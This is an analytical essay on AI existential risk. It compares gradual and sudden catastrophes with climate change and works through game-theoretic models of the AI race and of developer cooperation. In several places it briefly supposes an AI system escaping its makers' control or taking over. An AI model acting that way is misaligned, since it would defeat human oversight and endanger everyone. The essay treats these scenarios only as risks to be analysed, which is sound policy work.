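Some dangers from AI could build up gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. She compares the accumulative kind to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. In her scenario for 2040, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, attackers use household devices to reach power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

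The climate analogy works fairly well, although AI harms can also make one another worse. For example, people who have stopped believing the news may ignore a real warning about an attack on the power grid. The danger a company adds therefore depends partly on what other companies have already done.

A decisive AI catastrophe is more like nuclear war than pollution. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's contrast between nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, and climate change, which comes from "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world". Waiting for damage and then tightening the rules might work for gradual AI risks but would be a poor plan for sudden ones.

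Even a long warning may not be enough to prevent harm. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the history of climate change as sobering. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Yet Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reported that total emissions were heading for a record that year, despite a small fall in fossil-fuel emissions.

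Climate change leaves some room for recovery. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a breach of the 1.5°C limit "inevitable" but temporary, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Countries could in principle cool the planet by removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the Global Carbon Project calculates that new removal methods offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions. Recovery would be slow and would not restore everything people had lost. After human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody could attempt a recovery.

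### Why fish might be easier to save

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most global collective action problems become easier to solve with time and that AGI is an exception. Its first example is overfishing. The essay ranks each result from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and lists one fisher's result before the others'.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone fishes sustainably | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
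| One overfishes, the others do not | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| One holds back, the others overfish | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Everyone overfishes | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Overfishing is a prisoner's dilemma in the short run. In the long run it becomes a stag hunt, because overfishing is less rewarding as fish stocks shrink, and fishers who meet season after season can punish cheats. According to the essay, climate change is likely to become a stag hunt too as the damage mounts.

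AGI lacks the features that change the payoffs in the fishing game over time. Using AI does not deplete it, and the first developer to build AGI might extend its lead or even end the competition for good. No polluter can gain that kind of advantage by polluting the atmosphere first. A fishing fleet can also see its catches shrink, whereas a company may not know how carelessly its rival is working. The essay therefore gives AI developers the short-run fishing payoffs permanently. Mutual caution is best for humanity, but each developer still expects to gain more by racing ahead while the other holds back.

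The essay is too hopeful that visible damage to fisheries will persuade people to act in time. Bengio points out that many fisheries closed because there was nothing left to catch. In Gordon's model, boats can keep fishing until nobody makes a profit. AI development is also not necessarily a single contest. Companies release one model after another and can respond to how their rivals behaved last time, unless one company gains a lead that the others cannot recover from.

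The essay also contains a good argument against its own conclusion. Winning the race is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it builds, and racing makes control less likely. A developer that expected to lose control would rank winning the race near 1, not 4, and the game would start to resemble a stag hunt. Fishers can see fish becoming scarce, but AI developers would need researchers to demonstrate that powerful systems can escape their makers' control, and would also need to know that their rivals believed it.

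### Counting tonnes and watching laboratories

Almost everyone contributes to climate change, but not equally. The Global Carbon Project attributes 32% of fossil emissions to China alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI as harder to govern than climate because it moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The points about speed and competition are persuasive, but the point about actors is less persuasive for the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to build. Having so few builders makes governance easier, but it may not last. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on what AI safety can learn from climate policy, warns that prevention works only while there are few builders.

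Emissions are much easier to monitor than AI risk. Researchers can estimate most of them from the fuel countries burn. In November 2026, Carbon Brief reported that fossil emissions were projected to change by between -1.5% and +0.6% that year, although emissions from changes in land use were harder to estimate. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* considers AI's impacts harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in rivalry between states.

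Inspectors could count AI chips, but the count alone would not show how much danger the chips pose, because that depends on what their owners do with them. A tonne of coal, by contrast, releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide. AI development is also harder to monitor than nuclear testing. *Why AGI is not like climate change* notes that a nuclear test sends detectable waves through the ground, while AI development happens inside data centres, where outsiders have few reliable ways to check it.

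### Lessons from climate policy

A remedy can work by making the safer choice cheaper, even if countries remain as selfish as before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer. Scientists agreed on the danger, manufacturers had other chemicals to use, and poorer countries received money and technology. Clean energy has had a similar effect on climate policy. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project, and half of the emissions that they and other renewables avoid are in China. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many climate campaigners had seen China as an obstacle for years, which suggests that a country that looks like a permanent free rider may change its behaviour when its interests change.

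AI developers do not yet have a remedy for AI risk comparable to solar panels for carbon emissions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Reuters that people could deal with climate change if they "just stop burning carbon", but that for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Fortune, 2023). Shared safety research therefore has to come before, or at least alongside, any attempt to spread a remedy.

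Scientific assessment is another useful precedent. The Ethics Centre has called for an AI body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the evidence for governments. Such a panel could be even more valuable for AI because the danger is harder to see, though climate history gives little reason to expect that agreement on the evidence alone will produce action. As with climate change, it makes sense to prepare for harms such as fake media and lost jobs while trying to prevent them, but preparation offers little protection against a decisive catastrophe.

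Across-the-board cuts are a less suitable model for AI risk. Countries can reduce warming by each cutting emissions by the same percentage, because every tonne has the same effect. In the example with one reckless developer and nine careful ones, halving every developer's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 26.9% to 14.0%. A minimum safety standard that brought only the reckless developer's risk down to 1% would lower it to 9.6%, without requiring anything more of the other nine.

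## Is the race between AI developers a prisoner's dilemma?

Rival developers might agree on a minimum safety standard, but each would be tempted to cheat if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are in a stag hunt instead, trust can be enough for them to keep the agreement.

Many people assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in a close race any arms control agreement on AI would be "extremely unstable", because a state that broke it might gain a permanent lead. A 2026 post on LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes him as an example of a common mistake. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a hurried developer is to lose control of its AI, and simple models help show which facts matter.

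### Two countries and two speeds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a single choice. Two countries decide at the same time whether to move at a cautious pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. The winner gets *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

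When both countries are cautious, each expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives its gain from accelerating:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

The first term, the temptation to accelerate, is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation is greater than *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

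If a country's rival accelerates, the country expects *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* from staying cautious and 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* from accelerating too. The cost *c* is the same in both cases, so accelerating is better by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Once its rival has accelerated, the shared cost gives a country no reason to hold back, however large that cost is.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. The temptation is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. With a shared cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives country 1's result first.

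| *c* = 1 | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is cautious** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

A country that accelerates gets a payoff of 6.6 instead of 6 if its rival is cautious, and 5 instead of 3.4 if its rival also accelerates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were cautious. If the shared cost is 3, the race is instead a stag hunt, in which each country does best by being cautious if its rival is cautious and accelerating if its rival accelerates.

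| *c* = 3 | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is cautious** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

A country that accelerates alone now gets a payoff of only 4.6, so if both countries are cautious, neither has a reason to accelerate. But if both are already accelerating, either one would reduce its payoff from 3 to 1.4 by slowing down alone, so both keep accelerating.

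Some of the model's assumptions make the race look harder to stop than it may be. The model sets the shared cost at *c* whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second accelerating country raised the cost from 3 to 6, both would get 0 in the bottom right cell. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get more by staying cautious (1.4), so caution would be the best choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues also point out that haste might not help a country win, because minor accidents could turn the public against AI and stall its development.

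### When the race goes on for years

Countries can change their pace as they go, so modeling the race as a single choice is too simple. Repetition often makes cooperation easier, because players who cheat can expect retaliation later. Repetition does not help if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so everyone cheats, which leaves no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat of retaliation can work.

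The race to AGI has no known last round, but AGI itself ends it, and a country that cheats may win before its rival can respond. Abraham and colleagues examine a strategy called grim trigger, in which each country stays cautious until the other accelerates and then accelerates for good. Let *r* be the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. A country that breaks the agreement has a head start for one round only, so it gains the temptation only if AGI arrives in that round. It bears the cost *c* whenever AGI arrives, because by then at least one country will have accelerated. Leaving aside any income earned before AGI, cooperation holds if

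*c* > *r*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

In the example with *c* = 1, *r* must therefore be below 62.5%. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, cheating brings an expected gain of 0.16 and a loss of 1, so the prisoner's dilemma no longer prevents cooperation. If the chance is 80%, the expected gain is 1.28 and the agreement fails. Retaliation is therefore a weak threat when countries believe AGI is close.

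Slow detection has the same effect, because a round lasts until a rival notices cheating and responds. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each month and cheating goes unnoticed for a year, the chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices is 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%, which is too high for the agreement to hold.

Countries also earn money from ordinary AI products before AGI arrives. These earnings, called interim returns in the RAND model, can determine whether mutual caution is stable even when both countries agree about the dangers of AGI. With *r* at 10%, nine rounds pass on average before the one in which AGI arrives. Suppose that each country commits to one pace from the start. In the stag hunt with *c* = 3, a country that accelerates alone ends up with 4.6 instead of 6, a loss of 1.4. If accelerating also earned it an extra 0.2 a round, it would collect 1.8 along the way, and mutual caution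 would no longer be stable. The reverse can happen in the prisoner's dilemma with *c* = 1, where accelerating alone brings a net gain of 0.6. If customers preferred carefully tested products, so that the cautious pace earned 0.1 more a round, the extra 0.9 would outweigh that gain and make mutual caution stable.

### How likely does doom have to be?

The cost *c* in the RAND model combines the probability of a disaster with its severity, while the LessWrong post separates them. In the post's model, two rivals each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. If both do, each has an even chance of winning. A winner that keeps control of its AI gets *W*, and the loser gets −*W*, because the winner's gain comes from the loser. With probability *d*, the winner loses control and both get *D*, a large negative number that represents doom.

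A side that builds alone expects (1 − *d*)*W* − *d*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss from doom. This is better than the 0 it would get by holding back only if *W* is greater than *d*(*W* + |*D*|). Building alone therefore stops paying once

*d* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50%. If doom is 9 times as bad, it is at 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, it is at 1%.

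Above the crossover, the game is a stag hunt, because a side still does better to build if its rival is building. Building then does not change the chance of doom, and if the winner keeps control, it gives the side an even chance of *W* or −*W* instead of a certain −*W*. With *W* = 10 and *D* = −90, one side's expected results are as follows.

| Chance of doom | Neither builds | It builds alone | Its rival builds alone | Both build |
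|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (prisoner's dilemma) | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% (stag hunt) | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is no model for AI. He wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so nobody can retaliate afterwards. He concluded that an agreement could work only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The post's formula puts the crossover that high only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The post also notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more. If they also think doom is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good, they are at or above the crossover by their own estimates.

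The fear of losing does not affect the crossover, because a side deciding whether to build alone compares the prospect of winning or doom with a world in which nobody builds. In the RAND model, the loser's payoff does matter, because even two cautious countries are heading for AGI and one of them will lose. An agreement not to build superintelligence may therefore be easier to keep than an agreement to build it carefully, if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

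The post assumes that if the first superintelligence is under its makers' control, it will stop any later AI from causing doom, and that if it has escaped control, nobody will be able to stop it. In a reply to a comment, the post's author accepts that the result changes if the loser's AI can also cause doom. If both AIs are equally dangerous and fail independently, a 20% chance of doom for each gives a combined chance of 36%, and each builder expects −0.36 × 90 = −32.4. Holding back while the rival builds gives −26, so a side should hold back even if its rival builds. With these payoffs, the game is a stag hunt only when each AI's chance of doom is between 10% and about 11%, and above that neither side has any reason to build.

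Other comments question the payoffs. One reader suggests that winning could be as good as doom is bad, since the winner's values might shape the whole future. Leaders may not think on that scale, but they might hope that superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. The author doubts that government officials think this way, although company heads might. The objection is serious because a leader who thought winning was as good as doom was bad would have a crossover of 50%, and most people would not share that leader's reasons for taking the risk.

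The same reader argues that a victorious rival would probably not wipe out the losers and might share many of their values. As the author replies, this makes losing less bad but does not move the crossover. But if losing is less bad than winning is good, and the chance of doom is very low, both sides may prefer a race to a pause. The two sides would then have no collective action problem, although everyone else might still object.

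### Racing against oneself

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whom the post credits, compares an ordinary arms race with two games in which building is dangerous to the builder. In all three games, a side loses 1 by building and can take 10 from its rival if it builds alone. In the "suicide race", building by either side destroys everyone, and each side loses 10. In the "safety-or-suicide race", the chance of destruction is 50%.

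| | Neither builds | It builds alone | Its rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, nobody has a reason to build in the second, and the third is a stag hunt. With Grace's payoffs, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of destruction passes 45%, and building stops making sense at 90%. She made up the payoffs and scored extinction as no worse than conquest, so these thresholds are probably too high.

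If AI is dangerous enough, people need information more than a treaty. Grace compares building it to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without any agreement because they know it would be bad for them. Governments could likewise decide for their own sake not to build dangerous AI, as long as they understood the danger.

Going faster may be a mistake even if a rival is certain to race. In one of Grace's models, a developer divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of its safety work also benefits its rival. She set the chance of doom from an unsafe system at only 7%, made the rival more likely to misuse a victory, and assumed the rival put all its effort into speed. The developer's best response was still to put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a better chance of winning. This holds only if rivals use each other's safety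 research, which they may not.

In the Time article that compared developers to a crowd on thin ice, Grace wrote that the winner of the race "may be advanced AI itself". Her later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), answers people who point out that companies plainly are racing. It imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities really are racing, but that does not show that winning would be good for them. This matters because companies use the race to excuse the risks they impose on other people, and that excuse requires racing to be in their interest.

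Advocates of a race say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such an advantage would also make racing dangerous, because a rival that was falling behind might attack data centres before the project was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic. Even if its owners kept control, they could use it to overthrow their own government, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

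The first two dangers threaten almost everyone in the winning country. The third is a weaker deterrent, because the people who decide to race may expect to hold the power themselves.

*Against racing to AGI* starts with a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs in stages until the game becomes a stag hunt. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and restraint while the rival races 0. The danger of catastrophe lowers the value of mutual racing to 1. The value of racing alone then falls to 3, because the leader may not be able to dominate its rivals. Rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not bring military dominance.

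These changes are not enough to produce a stag hunt. A country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. The paper produces a stag hunt by raising the value of mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would make both AI and international relations safer. Its conclusion therefore depends on cooperation bringing these additional benefits.

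A race can also harm everyone in it and still be hard to leave. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals that each try to deploy AGI before the other. A catastrophe would hurt both, whoever caused it, so that harm cancels out when a rival compares moving now with being beaten. The rivals deploy early even when they expect to lose by it, and small disasters that serve as warnings do not slow them down. The harm also cancels out in the RAND model, but only against a rival that is going to accelerate. Tan's result describes the bad equilibrium in a stag hunt well, but it does not rule out the good one.

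Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a similar result for companies. Once the market exceeds a critical size, companies in their model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### What the racers believe

Leaders act on the danger they perceive, whatever the true danger is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safer. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the perceived cost of losing control, *C*, against it. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, and with the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that the paper considers, its formulas give these results:

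| Perceived cost of losing control | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they do not |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause easier to agree on, even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

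The formulas also allow for unequal states. Suppose one state would win nine times out of ten if both moved at the same pace. When *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, this leader pauses whatever the weaker state does, because it has little to gain by hurrying. The weaker state races, because racing gives it the best chance of catching up. Trust would not help, because the weaker state would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

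Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived danger is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gained more than 30,000 signatures, and that year's Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Both show that the subject has become respectable, but they are weak evidence about which game governments think they are in. A government can sincerely sign such a declaration and still think that a rival's victory would be worse than the risk it describes.

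A race can occur even if one side is worried about the risk. In the RAND model, both countries assess the risk in the same way. Suppose instead that country 1 puts the shared cost at 3 and country 2 puts it at 1. By its own estimate, country 2 is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it will accelerate whatever country 1 does. If country 1 knows this, it will accelerate too, because it estimates its payoff as 3 if it accelerates and only 1.4 if it stays cautious. Polborn (2025) found a similar pattern in a model of competitors for a prize, in which the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of risky activity can be an equilibrium. Persuading the least worried developer may therefore do more good than further alarming the others, especially in a race with many developers.

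### How much trust is enough?

The amount of assurance that a stag hunt requires depends on the payoffs. Let *q* be the chance that a country gives to its rival staying cautious. In the RAND model, caution is the better choice if

*q* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*.

With a temptation of 1.6 and a cost of 3, a country has to be more than 53% sure that its rival will show restraint. If the cost were 8, it would need to be only 20% sure. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the worse a race would be, the less trust it takes to avoid one, so verification "could be far from perfect". In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 and mutual racing only 1, and a country needs to be just over 11% sure of its rival's restraint.

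The LessWrong model is less encouraging near its crossover. When doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is just enough to make an agreement possible, but only if each side is certain that the other is complying. At a 20% chance of doom, each side needs 44% confidence, and at 50%, about 11%. A greater fear of losing raises the confidence needed, though it does not move the crossover. If losing were 5 times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% chance of doom would rise from 44% to 71%. Aschenbrenner's worry about states breaking out of a treaty therefore still matters in a stag hunt, particularly when the danger is moderate and defeat would be terrible.

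Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could trust each other simply by showing that they were rational. This is too optimistic, because racing is also rational for a state that expects its rival to race. In their own example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, despite the danger to everyone. If it put the chance that China would build at 5%, it would hold back.

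Evidence about what a rival is doing could change such an estimate. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide because it would currently need enormous data centres, although they accept that more efficient training could make hiding one easier. Inspections can reveal military secrets, which gives states a reason to refuse them even when they intend to comply with an agreement.

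*Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that races convinces its rivals that they must race to protect themselves, and makes them less likely to believe that mutual restraint is possible. It also argued in 2025 that governments were not yet in a true race to AGI, since they were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. A government that thought a race was inevitable could therefore cause one by racing.

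## What makes it easier or harder for many developers to cooperate?

AI companies have reasons to make their products safe, since customers can refuse to buy dangerous ones, injured people can sue, and regulators can impose fines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that despite these incentives, competition could lead companies to spend less on safety than is best for society, and less than the companies themselves would like.

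### Why companies usually make safe products

Customers prefer safe products, and a company that sells a dangerous one can lose its reputation and be held liable in court. In an ideal market, everyone knows how much harm a product will do, and all the harm falls on the people who buy it. Companies then have reason to spend the right amount on safety even without rules.

Customers and regulators have trouble pushing AI companies to make safe products. Customers cannot inspect a neural network for dangers, and even its developers have trouble predicting when it will fail. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as defendants whom a biased program wrongly rates as likely to reoffend. Regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules, and companies can move abroad to avoid the rules.

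Liability law also does less to deter the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million. It would not spend $1 billion to remove the danger, even though the expected benefit to society would be five times the cost.

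Competition can improve safety where customers notice the difference. A chatbot that keeps making mistakes loses users to a better one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect catastrophic risks. Its evidence includes reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports are consistent with the argument, but they don't show what the companies would have done without rivals.

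Askell and colleagues describe how neglect of safety could spread. If safety work takes time and the first company to market gains most, a company can get ahead by doing less of it, which gives its rivals a reason to do less too. They may all end up in the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues attribute their greater caution to regulation, liability and customers, which already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

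This argument depends on a first-mover advantage, the extra benefit of developing a technology first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can learn from a pioneer's research. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition can lead companies to deploy AI too early, because each wants to be first, or too late, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments.

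### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues say that a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level and defects if it does not. A cooperating company can still compete on everything else. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely.

| Factor | A company is more likely to cooperate if | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | it expects the others to cooperate | Companies let outsiders see how they test their models |
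| Shared upside | it gains more when all cooperate | Customers pay more for AI that they know is safe |
| Low exposure | it loses less by cooperating alone | A rival has promised to help a careful leader instead of racing it |
| Low advantage | it gains less by defecting alone | Regulators fine companies that skip safety tests |
| Shared downside | it loses more when all defect | Careless development would bring burdensome rules for the whole industry |

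OpenAI said in 2018 that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A company that believed this promise would have less to fear from taking its time. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, so a rival could not rely heavily on the promise.

AI developers could also commit in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this commitment, which would reduce what a company could gain by cutting corners and give everyone else a stake in the winner's success.

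Trust and payoffs affect each other. A fine for skipping tests makes a company less likely to skip them, so its rivals have more reason to trust it and to keep testing too. Distrust can spread in the same way, because a company that expects its rivals to skip tests has less reason to run its own.

### A threshold model

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) modelled cooperation in larger groups in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*. An earlier survey had found 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, and they wanted to know why such guidelines seemed to have so little effect. Their model divides a population of *Z* people, such as AI researchers, into groups of *N*, such as laboratories.

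Each person starts with an endowment *b* and either follows an ethical norm or ignores it. Following it costs a fraction *c* of the endowment, for example because the person turns down a lucrative contract. The group succeeds if at least *n*\* of its members cooperate. If it fails, there is a probability *r* that every member loses a fraction *m* of the endowment. Both *r* and *m* describe the danger as people perceive it. A cooperator's expected payoff is

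*b* − *cb* if at least *n*\* members cooperate, and

*b*(1 − *rm*) − *cb* if fewer do.

In a group with the same number of cooperators, a defector gets *cb* more, having paid nothing towards the result.

In a group of four that needs two cooperators, with *b* = 1, *c* = 0.1, *r* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.8, each member loses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on average if the group fails.

| Number of the other three who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
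|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.9 | 1 |

Cooperating is the better choice only if exactly one other member cooperates. Despite the paper's title, this is a threshold dilemma, like that of the households behind the river bank. It is not a tragedy of the commons, because nobody uses up a shared resource and defecting is not always the better choice.

People in the model imitate each other rather than calculate their best choice. At each step, one person compares the average payoff of their strategy with that of another person's, chosen at random. In the paper's simulations, the first person copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−5*g*</sup>), where *g* is the other strategy's average payoff minus their own. Someone averaging 0.8 copies someone averaging 0.9 with a probability of 62%, and the reverse switch has a probability of 38%. People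 also sometimes change strategy at random, which represents experiments and mistakes.

Whether cooperation spreads depends on how often one person's choice decides the outcome. Suppose a share *x* of the population cooperates and groups of four form at random. The chance that exactly one of the other three members cooperates is 3*x*(1 − *x*)². Cooperating always costs 0.1 and saves 0.4 when it is decisive, so it pays on average if

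0.4 × 3*x*(1 − *x*)² > 0.1.

Cooperators do better than defectors when between about 10% and 64% of developers cooperate. Within that range, cooperation spreads until it reaches about 64%, where defectors do just as well. Below about 10%, defectors do better and cooperation dies out, apart from random changes.

In a group of 20 that needs ten cooperators, one person's choice decides the outcome at most 18% of the time, whatever the share of cooperators. Cooperating then saves at most 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.07, less than its cost of 0.1, so defection takes over. Halving the cost to 0.05 or doubling the perceived loss from failure to 0.8 would make cooperation possible again.

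LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, with 100 people in groups of up to 20, follow the same pattern. Small groups, low costs and high perceived danger all favour cooperation. Laboratory experiments with similar games also suggest that perceived danger has this effect. Cooperation is easier, too, when a smaller fraction of a group's members must cooperate for the group to succeed. If all four people in the example had to cooperate, more than 63% of the population would have to be cooperating before a person would benefit from joining them. In a group of 20 where everyone had to cooperate, the figure would be 93%.

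LaCroix and Mohseni recommend writing guidelines for small, independent groups such as single laboratories, letting members join voluntarily, and offering a few modest commitments instead of one demanding package. They doubted that a recommendation planned by UNESCO, which has 193 member states, would do much better than earlier guidelines. They also suggest that overstating a danger may do less harm than understating it. However, developers who discover an exaggeration may ignore the next warning.

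The advice about small groups applies when a group that breaks a norm mainly hurts itself, but not when any one group could cause a catastrophe. If 64% of people cooperate, a group of four succeeds about 86% of the time. A population of 100 has 25 such groups, and the chance that all of them succeed is less than 3%.

### Are more developers more dangerous?

The worry that larger groups find it harder to cooperate predates AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) summarises the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that each new member makes one party's restraint matter less, while the temptation to defect stays the same.

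*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a race to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

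Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, and all teams choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, since either way the AI works with probability *s*. But the team also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore

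1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. If *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams take full precautions, while five run a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five would lower the risk to 20%.

More teams can also make this race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. When skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. With *μ* at 10 and *e* at 1, the formulas give a 1.3% risk for two teams and 0.5% for five.

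*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, models how competition could make the race to AGI less safe (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Companies in the model divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each company spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

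Giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. In a market with few companies, more resources can make AGI safer because each company can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical market size at which reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the companies, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small market.

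Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, although she acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. The study also finds that a cautious public project could help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to slow down. Both proposals rest on the model's assumption that companies see enormous value in being first.

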